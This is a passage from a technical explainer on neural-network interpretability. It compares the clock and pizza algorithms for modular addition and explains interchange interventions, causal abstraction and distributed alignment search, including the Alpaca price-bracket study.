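Pairs with the same answer can have averages in opposite directions from the center. For example, with p = 7 and k = 1, the pairs (1, 2) and (5, 5) both have the answer 3, but the average of the first lies at 77 degrees and that of the second at 257 degrees. This is because 5 + 5 = 10 = 3 + 7, and the formula halves the angle, so the extra 7 adds half a turn instead of a full one. All pairs with the same answer therefore have their averages on one line through the center. The points closer to this line than to any other answer's line form two opposite slices, hence the name "pizza".

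The algorithm has to treat opposite slices alike, and absolute values do this, since |x| is the same for x and −x. They are also easy for a ReLU layer, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Write (x, y) for the coordinates of the average. Then

|x| − |y| = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · (|cos(w(a + b)/2)| − |sin(w(a + b)/2)|).

The next step uses the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. It is exact when t is a multiple of 45 degrees and is never off by more than 0.17. With t = w(a + b)/2, it doubles the angle and so undoes the halving:

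|x| − |y| ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b).

The same operation on axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine:

(|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · sin w(a + b).

From here the pizza algorithm proceeds like the clock. It multiplies the two results by the constants cos wc and sin wc and adds them, so the logit for c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c).

This is the clock logit multiplied by an extra factor. Zhong and colleagues prove that any weighted sum of the four embedding coordinates that treats a and b alike contains cos(w(a − b)/2) as a factor, so this factor appears in the first step of every procedure that begins by adding the two embeddings.

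### Why the answers agree when p is odd

The extra factor would be zero only if the angle w(a − b)/2, which equals πk(a − b)/p, were an odd multiple of π/2. That would require

2k(a − b) = p × (an odd number).

The left side is even. If p is odd, the right side is odd, so the equation has no solution and the factor is always positive. For each input, the pizza logits are then the clock logits all multiplied by the same positive number, so the two ideal formulas rank all p candidates identically and give the same top answer.

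The proof applies only to the ideal formula, which the recipe with absolute values approximates. In an illustrative calculation, the recipe misplaces the angle w(a + b) by up to about 3.2 degrees. With p = 7 and one circle of frequency 1, neighboring answers are 51 degrees apart, so the error does not change the answer. With p = 59, they are only 6.1 degrees apart, so an error above 3.05 degrees produces a wrong answer. For the input (1, 2), the recipe places the sum at 2.49 instead of 3, so it outputs 2. The trained pizza network whose weights Zhong and colleagues examined had a more elaborate approximation, with 44 hidden units for a single circle.

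When p is even, the pizza formula fails on some inputs, even in its ideal form. With p = 12 and k = 1, the inputs are arranged like the hours on a clock face, where 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs average to the center, so all twelve pizza logits are zero for each pair, and the logits don't distinguish 1 + 7 = 8 from 2 + 8 = 10. The clock algorithm still gives the correct answer a logit of 1 on such inputs, which separates the two algorithms on 12 of the 144 input pairs.

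When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly opposite. With p = 59 and k = 1, the factor falls to 0.027 for numbers that are 29 steps apart. The correct answer still scores highest, but only by about 0.00015, so a small disturbance elsewhere in the network could make a wrong answer score higher.

### What the logits reveal

The difference is visible with p = 7. The table gives the logits of the ideal formulas for k = 1 on two inputs whose answer is 3. These are illustrative calculations, not measurements on a trained network.

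| Candidate answer | Clock, (1, 2) and (0, 3) | Pizza, (1, 2) | Pizza, (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.90 | −0.81 | −0.20 |
| 1 | −0.22 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| **3** | **1.00** | **0.90** | **0.22** |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| 5 | −0.22 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| 6 | −0.90 | −0.81 | −0.20 |

The clock logits depend only on a + b, so they are the same for both inputs. The pizza logits also depend on a − b, and 0 and 3 are nearly opposite on a circle of seven points, so these logits differ between the two inputs. Both algorithms still give 3 as the top answer for both inputs. They agree on the top answer for all 49 input pairs, so to an observer who sees only that answer, the two algorithms have the same traces and are bisimilar.

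An observer who sees the logits can distinguish the two algorithms with these two inputs. The overall scale of the logits doesn't matter, because the clock's correct logit is the same on both inputs, while the pizza's is a quarter as large on (0, 3) as on (1, 2). Sampling would also reveal the difference. If a network converted these logits to probabilities with a softmax, the clock would answer 3 in about 31% of samples on either input, and the pizza would do so in about 29% on (1, 2) and 18% on (0, 3).

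Which logits the observer records also matters. Zhong and colleagues mention a variant of the pizza algorithm, uncommon in trained networks, that finds the slice directly by measuring how far the average extends along the line for each answer c. Its logits are |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · |cos(w(a + b − c)/2)|. The variant and the ordinary version rank the candidates identically and give the correct answer the same logit, 0.90 on (1, 2) and 0.22 on (0, 3), but their logits for wrong answers differ. On (1, 2), candidate 0 gets 0.20 in the variant and −0.81 in the ordinary version.

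Even matching logits would not establish which algorithm a network implements. A program could add the angles with products, as the clock does, and then multiply the result by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. It would produce the pizza's ideal logits on every input without ever averaging two points. Zhong and colleagues define the pizza algorithm by this factor in the output rather than by the circuit that produces it. This convention is workable for classifying networks, but it makes "pizza" partly a name for a pattern of behavior.

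### Several circles at once

Trained networks use several circles with different frequencies and add up the logits from each. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the transformers that Nanda and colleagues analyzed had between three and eight frequencies. This helps the clock algorithm because the cosines all reach 1 at the correct answer but largely cancel at the others. With p = 7 and the frequencies 1, 2 and 3, the correct answer gets a total of 3 and every wrong answer gets −0.5.

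Using several circles also helps the pizza algorithm, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. The table shows the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| on each of the three circles, and each column adds up to the correct answer's total logit.

| Frequency k | (1, 2) | (0, 3) | (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.901 | 0.223 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.623 | 0.901 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.223 | 0.623 | 1 |
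| Total | 1.747 | 1.747 | 3 |

The input (0, 3) is weak on the first circle but strong on the second. The correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer grows from 0.08 with one circle to 1.52 with three. In one of Zhong and colleagues' pizza networks, accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

This repair also makes the algorithms harder to tell apart. Once all three circles contribute, the pizza algorithm's correct logit no longer differs between (1, 2) and (0, 3). An observer would need an input with two equal numbers, such as (5, 5), on which the pizza total rises to 3, whereas the clock total is 3 on every input.

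Adding more circles of this kind does not fix the pizza algorithm when p is even. On a clock face, the odd frequencies place 1 and 7 opposite each other, so their average is zero. The even frequencies place 1 and 7 on the same point, but they also place the correct answer, 8, on the same point as 2, so the two answers tie. Zhong and colleagues describe an "accompanying pizza" that does help. It embeds the inputs at twice the frequency of the output and reverses the sign, so its logit is −cos(w(a − b)) · cos w(a + b − c). For opposite points, −cos(w(a − b)) equals 1, and the logit distinguishes 8 from 2.

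But for neighboring points, the accompanying pizza has the wrong sign and counts against the correct answer. Adding it at half strength to an ordinary pizza avoids this problem. With m = |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, the combined factor is m − m² + 1/2, which lies between 0.5 and 0.75 for every pair. Half strength is an illustrative choice. The accompanying pizzas that Zhong and colleagues found in a trained network had little influence on its final predictions.

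### When the outputs fix the weights

Despite examples like these, a ReLU network's outputs can sometimes reveal how it computes. Its exact numerical outputs for every real-valued input in some region sometimes determine all its weights, apart from two kinds of change that never affect the network's function. One is to reorder the neurons in a layer together with their weights. The other is to multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number.

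N1 and N2, the small networks built from P1 and P2, show how additional inputs can help tell networks apart. Suppose both networks apply ReLU to their two hidden numbers. They still agree on all 1,000 triples of digits, because the hidden numbers are never negative and ReLU leaves them unchanged. On (1, −2, 3), however, N1's hidden numbers are −1 and 3, which ReLU turns into 0 and 3, so its total is 3. N2's hidden numbers are both 1, so its total is 2.

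The output of a ReLU network is made of flat pieces that meet in creases, and each crease marks the inputs at which some neuron switches on or off. The creases of first-layer neurons are straight, while those of later neurons bend where they cross an earlier neuron's crease. How much they bend depends on the weight between the two neurons. Two groups used this geometry to recover a network's weights from its outputs.

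Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, consider networks with one output and at least two neurons in each hidden layer, in which no hidden layer is wider than the layer before it. For every such architecture, they construct a network whose function determines its weights. Apart from a negligible set of degenerate cases, any other network of the same architecture that gives the same outputs on an open region of inputs must be a copy with its neurons reordered and rescaled. The theorem doesn't show that every network has this property.

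Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, state conditions that a given network may or may not meet:

- The network is fully connected, so each neuron receives input from every neuron in the layer before.
- The linear formula for the output changes at every crease.
- The creases of any two connected neurons cross.

Except in cases with probability zero, the creases of such a network then determine its architecture and the weights and biases of its hidden layers, up to reordering and rescaling. Rolnick and Körding also wrote a program that finds creases by querying a network. It recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks.

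Many networks fail such conditions. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) describes several ways weights can vary without changing the function. For example, if two neurons in adjacent layers are never active on the same input, the weight between them can change freely. Experiments with randomly initialized networks in the paper suggest that such freedom becomes almost certain as depth increases, and rare as width and input dimension grow together. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) extends the positive result to every architecture whose input and hidden layers have at least two neurons. But it also presents networks from which no neuron can be removed, yet whose weights can vary in ways other than reordering and rescaling.

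The theorems don't settle whether a modular-addition network runs the clock or the pizza algorithm. They assume that two networks have identical numerical outputs, while the ideal clock and pizza formulas share only their ranking of the answers. The proposed networks also differ in architecture, since the clock account describes a transformer that uses attention to multiply, rather than a fully connected ReLU network.

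Even among ReLU networks, different architectures can compute the same function everywhere. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give the example

ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

Both sides equal 0 when x is negative, x when x is between 0 and 1, and 1 when x is at least 1. The left side is a network with two hidden layers and the right side is a network with one, so a theorem that covers only networks with the same architecture doesn't apply.

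However, networks with different weights can implement the same algorithm. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) lists changes that preserve a network's function, such as adding an idle neuron, or duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. A clock network with a few neurons duplicated this way would still implement the clock algorithm.

A more basic obstacle is the finite number of inputs. Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2022), in *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, point out that earlier theorems for ReLU networks assume the function is known on an open set, while a network can be tested on only finitely many inputs. For p = 59, the whole task consists of 3,481 isolated points. If a network adds two 128-dimensional embeddings, the 59 embedding vectors span at most 59 dimensions. The next layer's weights can change along the remaining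 dimensions, of which there are at least 69, without affecting any output.

The clock and pizza algorithms could be told apart by their answers if inputs could lie between the tokens. With p = 7 and k = 1, the numbers 0.25 and 3.75 add up to 4 and are exactly half a circle apart. The clock formula gives the answer 4 a logit of 1, while the pizza formula gives every answer a logit of 0. But no token stands for 0.25, so testing a network this way would require overwriting its embeddings with vectors that no input produces, which is itself an intervention.

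## Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

An interchange intervention replaces a value in a network's run on one input with the value the network computed on another input. The tester makes the same replacement in the algorithm and compares the two outputs. Because the new value comes from a real run, the tester doesn't have to invent one, such as an embedding for 0.25. Causal abstraction is the theory that defines which results these comparisons must produce for the algorithm to count as a correct description of the network.

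### One swap, step by step

The small network N1 has the hidden state (a + b, c) and outputs the sum of these two numbers. The hypothesis is that N1 runs P1, which computes s = a + b and returns s + c, and that the first hidden number corresponds to s. The base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 9).

1. Run N1 on the base. The hidden state is (3, 3) and the answer is 6.
2. Run N1 on the source. The hidden state is (9, 9) and the answer is 18.
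3. Return to the base run and replace the first hidden number with the source's 9. The hidden state is now (9, 3).
4. Let the network finish the run. It answers 12.
5. Make the same swap in P1. On the source s is 9, and c is still 3, so P1 returns 12.

The answers match, and 12 is not the correct sum for either input. P2 predicts 15 instead, because it computes t = b + c, which is 14 on the source, and returns a + t = 1 + 14. No choice of neurons in N1 produces 15.

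| Hidden numbers swapped | New hidden state | N1 answers | P2 predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (9, 3) | 12 | 15 |
| Second | (3, 9) | 12 | 15 |
| Both | (9, 9) | 18 | 15 |

One pair of inputs is not enough to identify s. On this pair, swapping the second number also gives 12, so the wrong neuron would pass. With the source (4, 5, 6), swapping that number gives 3 + 6 = 9, while P1 still predicts 12. Geiger, Lu and colleagues therefore require a match for every base and every source, which means a million pairs for triples of digits. They also give P1 a second intermediate variable, w, which holds a copy of c, and test it in the same way. N1 passes both tests. Swapping the first number always gives a′ + b′ + c, and swapping the second always gives a + b + c′, as P1 predicts, where primes mark the source's values.

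Many researchers call interchange interventions *activation patching*. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues propose treating the two terms as synonyms, although some papers also use "patching" for other edits, such as deleting a component.

### Why no alignment can rescue P2

The table covers only swaps of whole neurons, so it doesn't rule out an alignment map that finds P2's t spread over both hidden numbers. A short proof shows that no such map exists.

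The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) have the same hidden state in N1, (3, 3). Suppose both receive the value t = 14 from the source (4, 5, 9). P2 returns 1 + 14 = 15 for the first input and 2 + 14 = 16 for the second. Under any alignment map, the swap builds the new hidden state only from the hidden states of the base and the source. These hidden states are the same for both inputs, so N1 gives the same answer for both, and at least one answer must differ from P2's prediction.

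The proof makes no assumption about the form of the map, so it also covers non-linear maps. P2 needs the value of a, but N1 has only a + b after its first layer.

It assumes that the swap happens in the hidden state. Swapping the inputs b and c would give 1 + 5 + 9 = 15, as P2 predicts, but every network that adds correctly passes that test, including N1. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues exclude this case by aligning intermediate variables only with parts of the network that come after the input.

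### Exact transformation and constructive abstraction

The formal definitions use two translations. The first, τ, turns a complete run of the network, with all its values, into a complete run of the algorithm. The second, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is an *exact transformation* of the network if, for every intervention I that ω covers,

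τ(the network's run under I) = the algorithm's run under ω(I).

In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same values as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm with it. Suppose the intervention I sets N1's first hidden number to 9 on the input (1, 2, 3). The network's hidden state is then (9, 3) and its answer is 12. τ translates these into s = 9, w = 3 and the answer 12. The translated intervention ω(I) sets s to 9 in P1, which produces the same three values.

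Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues build this definition on one by Rubenstein and colleagues (2017). It allows τ to be any translation of whole runs. *Constructive abstraction*, which Beckers and Halpern (2019) introduced, is stricter because it requires a translation built from separate parts:

- Each variable of the algorithm gets its own group of network variables, and the groups don't overlap.
- The value of each algorithm variable depends only on the values in its group.
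- Network variables that correspond to nothing in the algorithm go into a leftover group.

The groups then determine which interventions on the network correspond to which interventions on the algorithm. In N1, the first hidden number belongs to s and the second to w. Beckers and Halpern gave examples of exact transformations that are not constructive abstractions, so the extra requirement excludes some translations.

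Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that any such alignment amounts to three simpler steps. Suppose a variant of N1 splits a + b equally between two neurons and has an idle neuron. The first step drops the idle neuron, and the second merges the two halves into one variable. The third step, which this network doesn't need, treats several values as one, for example when an algorithm records only whether a number is positive. The resulting algorithm can have only a few dependencies even if every neuron in one layer of the network feeds every neuron in the next.

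### Which values an intervention may use

An intervention can in principle set a variable to any value. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives an example from a small network that answers True when its output is above zero. On one input, a hidden number is −0.34 and the output is −1.2. Setting the hidden number to 1.34 raises the output to 0.48, so the answer becomes True.

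An interchange intervention uses only hidden values that some input produces. Each hidden value can therefore be translated into the value that the algorithm's variable takes on the same input. If two inputs give the same hidden value but different values of the variable, this translation is not well defined and the abstraction fails. This happens with N1 and P2, because N1's hidden value is the same on (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3), but P2's t is 5 on the first and 4 on the second.

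Because of the restriction, the swaps also don't test values that no input produces. Suppose a network works like N1 but treats any first hidden number above 18 as 18. Two digits never add up to more than 18, so all million swaps give the answers that P1 predicts. But if someone sets the first hidden number to 30 on (1, 2, 3), the network answers 18 + 3 = 21, while P1 returns 33. An engineer who doubled the stored sum on (9, 9, 0) would get 18 instead of 36. The swaps are enough for someone who wants to know how the network processes ordinary inputs, but someone who plans to edit the network needs tests with the values that the edits will use.

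In a large network, a swap may combine part of the hidden state from the source with the rest from the base in a way that no input produces, even when each transplanted value occurs in normal runs. This cannot happen in N1, because any sum from 0 to 18 can occur with any digit c.

Older methods often replace a value with zero or with its average. The average of c over all digits is 4.5, a value that c never takes.

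### Interchange intervention accuracy

Exact abstraction either holds or fails, and trained networks seldom meet it perfectly. Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts:

IIA = (number of swaps with matching answers) / (number of swaps tested).

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) defines interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) as an average over pairs of inputs. It first decodes the network's logits into an answer, so differences in the logits that leave the top answer unchanged don't count. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA is the share of inputs on which the network and the algorithm agree.

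For N1 and P1, IIA is 100%. For P2, an illustrative count over all million pairs gives 6.7% when the alignment map assigns t the first hidden number, 10% when it assigns the second and 10% when it assigns both. The proof above also implies an upper limit of 13.3% for P2 under any alignment map. N1 can give only one answer for each combination of base state and source state, so the most matches would occur if that were always the answer P2 predicts most often for the combination. This would match on 133,000 of the million pairs.

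Because IIA is an average, a network can have an IIA of 99% and still depart from the algorithm on one important kind of input. Beckers and colleagues (2019) proposed a stricter measure, the largest discrepancy under any intervention. It suits cases where a single failure matters, but a few odd inputs can determine its value.

*Causal scrubbing*, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, also replaces internal values with values from other inputs, but mostly makes replacements that should not change the answer if the hypothesis is true. If N1 runs P1, its first hidden number on (1, 2, 3) can be replaced with the one from (2, 1, 7), because a + b is 3 for both, and the answer should still be 6. Suppose a tester wrongly hypothesizes that the second hidden number holds t. The tester could take that number from (7, 4, 1), where b + c is also 5, but N1 would then answer 3 + 1 = 4 instead of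 6. Causal scrubbing also randomizes everything that is irrelevant under the hypothesis, and its score is the share of the network's performance that remains. With an interchange intervention, the tester instead predicts a specific new answer, which tests whether changing the variable has the right effect. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues treat both methods as forms of causal abstraction.

### Distributed alignment search

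N1 is convenient because each variable has its own neuron. A trained network may spread a variable over many neurons. Consider a third illustrative network, N3, with the hidden state

(0.6s + 0.8c, 0.6c − 0.8s), where s = a + b.

N3's hidden state is N1's rotated by about 53 degrees, and N3's last layer undoes the rotation before it adds. The base (1, 2, 3) gives the hidden state (4.2, −0.6), and the source (4, 5, 9) gives (12.6, −1.8). Replacing the base's first hidden number with the source's gives a total of 17.76, so N3 outputs 18. Replacing the second instead gives 6.24, so N3 outputs 6. N3 outputs 12, as P1 predicts, only if the tester rotates both states back to (3, 3) and (9, 9), swaps the first coordinate to get (9, 3), and rotates the result forward again to (7.8, −5.4).

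For N3, the right rotation is known in advance. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* presents *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which learns a rotation from examples. DAS multiplies the hidden states of the base and source by a matrix R, replaces some of the base's new coordinates with the source's, multiplies the result by the inverse of R, and runs the rest of the network. R must be orthogonal, so it can only rotate or reflect the hidden state.

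Training changes R and leaves the network's weights fixed. For each pair of base and source, the algorithm supplies the answer y* that should follow the swap. The network, after the swap, gives y* some probability p_R(y*). The search minimizes

L(R) = average of −log p_R(y*) over all training pairs.

If the network gives the predicted answer a probability of 0.9, that pair adds 0.11 to the total. At 0.1, it adds 2.30. DAS repeatedly makes small adjustments to R that lower the average, searching for the rotation under which the network behaves most like the algorithm. Researchers then measure IIA on pairs not used in the search. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same kind of swap to train the network itself until its internal structure follows a chosen algorithm.

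DAS needs to know in advance how many coordinates a variable occupies. For a hidden state of 1,024 numbers, a thorough researcher would have to repeat the search for every size from 1 to 1,024. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed this step with a version called Boundless DAS. It gives each rotated coordinate a weight m between 0 and 1 and sets the coordinate to

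(1 − m) × base value + m × source value.

The search learns where the weights should rise from 0 and where they should fall back to 0. These transitions sharpen during training, and in the final test every weight is either 0 or 1.

### The Alpaca price-bracket study

The first applications of these ideas to trained language networks used small models and a single task. Geiger, Lu and colleagues trained two networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences full of words such as "every", "no" and "not". A network based on BERT, an early Transformer, scored 88%, and swaps showed that it partly followed the step-by-step logical procedure behind the dataset. An older type of network scored 46% and showed no such structure.

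Wu and colleagues then studied Alpaca, an instruction-following model that they had not trained for their task. It has 7 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026. They had difficulty finding a suitable task because the open models they tried, with 7 to 30 billion parameters, failed most problems that needed an intermediate step.

Wu and colleagues settled on a task in which the prompt gave a price bracket, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars, and then an amount. Alpaca had to answer "yes" if the amount was inside the bracket and "no" otherwise, and it was right 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues wrote down four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly, so correct answers alone could not distinguish between the algorithms.

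| Algorithm | Intermediate variable tested | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left Boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and Right Boundary | The same, and whether it is below the upper bound | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Mid-point Distance | The middle of the bracket | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket Identity | The bracket itself | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

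In one of their examples, a swap distinguishes between the candidates. The base input has an amount of 1.50 dollars and a bracket from 2.50 to 7.50, and the source input has an amount of 9.50 dollars and a bracket from 3.50 to 8.50. The correct answer to both is "no". In Left Boundary, the variable "above the lower bound" is true for the source. When that value is swapped into the base, the base amount counts as above the lower bound, and since 1.50 is also below 7.50, Left Boundary predicts "yes".

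The other algorithms, worked out here for comparison, predict "no". Mid-point Distance uses the source's mid-point of 6.00, and 1.50 is 4.50 away from it, more than half the bracket's width of 2.50. Bracket Identity uses the source's bracket, which doesn't contain 1.50.

Wu and colleagues searched seven of Alpaca's 32 layers, at every token from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt. They used 20,000 examples to train each search and 1,000 new ones to test it. The two boundary algorithms reached an IIA at or above Alpaca's own accuracy. IIA can exceed accuracy because a swap sometimes moves the model from a wrong state into a better one. The learned variables took up only 5–10% of the hidden state.

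A search over 16.8 million adjustable numbers might find a rotation that scores well in almost any network, so its scores need controls. At one important position, replacing the learned rotation with a random one lowered the IIA of Left and Right Boundary from 0.83 to 0.53. Wu and colleagues also ran the search on a network of the same design with random weights, which could not do the task. IIA reached 69%, barely above the 66% from always giving the most common answer. The search could also make this network favor the words "dog" and "give" instead of "yes" and "no".

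What distinguished Alpaca from the random network was that its alignments carried over to new conditions:

- An alignment for Left Boundary, learned on the bracket from 5.49 to 8.49, had an IIA of 0.94. On a bracket from 2.51 to 5.51 it reached 0.95.
- With irrelevant sentences in front of the instruction, such as "Kiwis fly in their dreams", the alignment for both boundaries still reached 0.83.
- It also reached 0.83 when the instruction asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no".
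- On inputs that Alpaca answered wrongly, IIA was 0.71. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model may use the same mechanism there and narrowly miss the right answer.

In the random network, IIA fell to 0% on all of these checks.

The evidence that Alpaca uses a boundary check is strong, but the evidence against the other two algorithms is weaker. A mid-point may be harder to find than a boundary check, because it can take hundreds of values while a boundary check is a yes-or-no variable. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a failed search doesn't prove that the structure is missing, because Boundless DAS can miss variables that the network stores in a highly non-linear way. They also don't choose between the two boundary algorithms, and they don't need to, because Left Boundary is Left and Right Boundary with one variable left out. Both can be correct descriptions at different levels of detail.

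### Later comparisons

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) applies DAS to a similar choice between explanations. To decide whether 3 kilograms is more than 2,000 grams, a model could convert both quantities to a common scale and compare the results, or it could compare the numbers and the units separately and combine the two differences. In exact arithmetic, the two procedures always agree. With base-10 logarithms, the first compares log 3,000 = 3.48 with log 2,000 = 3.30. The second adds the difference between the numbers, −2.82, to the difference between the units, 3, and gets 0.18, which is positive, so 3 kilograms is more.

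The study found that swapping the separate differences in number and in unit steered the models' decisions more strongly than swapping the values of the whole quantities. This favors the second explanation. But the paper calls the models' procedures heuristics, so they may not combine the two differences exactly, and their answers may differ from the exact procedure's.

Different candidate algorithms may best describe a network on different inputs. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) tests several candidates on the language model GPT-2 small, fine-tuned on a toy arithmetic task. Its method assigns different inputs to different candidates while keeping the combination's accuracy under interchange interventions above a chosen level. Combining some of the candidates gave a stronger hypothesis than any of them alone.

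Low scores are harder to interpret. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses Boundless DAS to look for the carry in four-digit arithmetic, the 1 that passes from one column to the next. Swapping the learned component produced the exact predicted answer in one of 64 test pairs (1.6%) for one version of the model and eight of 64 (12.5%) for another. The models may not have a separate variable for the carry, or the search may have missed it, because it used only 1,024 training pairs, about a twentieth of what Wu and colleagues used, and tried only four layers.

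These studies can test only algorithms that someone has thought of. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out that there is no systematic method for choosing the candidates.

### Interventions as labelled actions

Bisimulation becomes an interchange intervention test if the modeler counts interventions among the labelled actions. The derivation below is illustrative and not a published theorem about neural networks.

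Give the algorithm and the network three kinds of action:

- *receive x*, which starts a run on the input x
- *swap s from x′*, which gives s the value it has on the input x′
- *answer y*, which ends the run

The swap changes the variable s in the algorithm and the part of the hidden state that the alignment map assigns to s in the network. *Bisimulation as a Logical Relation* (2020) defines bisimulation for two systems that have the same set of labels. Here, the algorithm and the network share labels only because the alignment map specifies which change in the network counts as "swap s".

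The enlarged systems are bisimilar exactly when the network gives the algorithm's answer after every input and every swap. For simplicity, we assume all swaps happen at the same layer.

- Suppose that the systems are bisimilar. Then they have the same traces. If the algorithm has the trace ⟨receive (1, 2, 3), swap s from (4, 5, 9), answer 12⟩, the network has it too. The answers therefore match after every swap.
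- Suppose that the answers match after every swap. A run may contain several swaps, but a second swap of the same variable cancels the first, and swaps of different variables have the same effect in any order. Any series of swaps is therefore equivalent to at most one swap per variable, and the two systems have the same traces. Both are deterministic, so they are also bisimilar.

If the algorithm has several variables, the second part has to cover swaps that change several at once, with a different source for each. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues include such swaps in their definition. Bisimilarity of the enlarged systems then amounts to an IIA of 100% over all inputs and all combinations of sources. This includes ordinary input-output agreement, because swapping in a value from the same input changes nothing.

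The enlarged systems also distinguish P1 from the network with the idle neuron, which ordinary bisimulation could not do. The earlier proof shows that N1 and P2 are not bisimilar under any alignment map. The enlarged systems are also deterministic, so bisimulation still adds nothing to a comparison of traces, and the additional power comes entirely from the new actions. Adding an action "set s to v" for every number v makes the test stricter, and the network that cuts off sums at 18 would fail it.

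*Causality and Decision-making* (Chakraborty, Caulfield and Pym, 2025) combines the two ideas outside neural networks. It models computer systems made of many interacting services, such as those behind a large website. An intervention replaces the rule governing a component's behavior for the rest of the run. The paper defines a logic that can express what would happen after an intervention, and uses bisimulation to characterize when two systems are equivalent in that logic.

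*On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (2019) defines equivalence without using bisimulation. Two simulation programs are equivalent if they give the same results under every computable intervention. The definition assumes that the programs share variables, because the same intervention has to apply to both. A trained network has no variable called s, so a researcher has to supply the alignment map before comparing it with the algorithm.

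## Telling clock from pizza inside trained networks

A trained network gives the same answers whether it adds angles, as the clock does, or averages points, as the pizza does, so researchers need other evidence to tell which algorithm it runs. Zhong and colleagues measured several properties of trained networks and concluded that both algorithms occur, depending largely on how much attention the network can use. In two later papers, researchers examined some of the same networks and concluded that they share one algorithm.

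### Swapping and stretching embeddings

The simplest interchange interventions, which replace a value with its counterpart from another input, don't distinguish even the ideal clock and pizza algorithms. One example uses p = 59, a single circle of frequency 1, the base input (10, 20) and the source input (7, 5). This calculation and the later ones on ideal algorithms are illustrations, not published experiments.

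- Swap the whole embedding of the first number, so that 7 replaces 10. Both algorithms answer 27.
- Swap the whole combined vector, which is the point at the summed angle in the clock and the average in the pizza. Both algorithms answer 12.

The first swap produces the same state as an ordinary run on (7, 20). After the second swap, the run continues exactly like an ordinary run on (7, 5). Both algorithms answer all ordinary inputs correctly, so these swaps can't make their answers differ.

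Multiplying one embedding by a positive number distinguishes the clock from the pizza. Suppose we triple the embedding of 10 and leave the embedding of 20 unchanged. In the clock, each product contains one coordinate from each embedding, so every product triples. The combined vector triples in length but keeps its direction. All 59 logits triple, and the clock still outputs 30.

In the pizza algorithm, tripling the first embedding gives it more weight in the average. Neighboring numbers are 6.1 degrees apart, so 10 lies at 61.0 degrees and 20 at 122.0 degrees. Their unweighted average points to 91.5 degrees, halfway between them, and doubling that angle gives the position of 30. With the embedding of 10 tripled, the average points to 75.1 degrees. Doubling this gives 150.2 degrees, which is 24.6 steps around the circle, so the algorithm outputs 25. Larger factors move the output toward 10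 + 10 = 20, and factors near zero move it toward 20 + 20 = 40.

The ideal pizza's wrong answer depends on the frequencies of its circles. With frequencies 17, 3 and 44, which Zhong and colleagues found in a trained pizza network, the ideal pizza outputs 20 after the same change, while the clock still outputs 30.

All 59 embeddings have length 1, so no input produces the tripled state, and swapping whole embeddings can't create it either. But swapping a single coordinate can also move the state off the circle. If the first coordinate of 10's embedding is replaced with the first coordinate of 2's, the clock outputs 27 and the pizza outputs 25. Whether interchange interventions distinguish the two algorithms therefore depends on which parts of the state the tester swaps.

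### Zhong and colleagues' measurements

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers in detail. Model A, which has constant attention, is their example of the pizza algorithm, and Model B, which has ordinary attention, is their example of the clock algorithm. One sentence in the paper swaps the two labels.

| Measurement | Kind of evidence | Model A (pizza) | Model B (clock) |
|---|---|---|---|
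| Distance irrelevance | Observation of the logits | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | Effect of very small changes to the embeddings | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Accuracy after circle isolation | Intervention on the embeddings | 32.8% with one circle, 91.4% with three | 100% with three |
| Variance explained | Observation of the logits after an intervention | About 99% by the pizza formula, 75% by the clock formula | Not reported |

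*Distance irrelevance* tests whether the correct answer's logit depends on a − b, as it does in the pizza. The measure is

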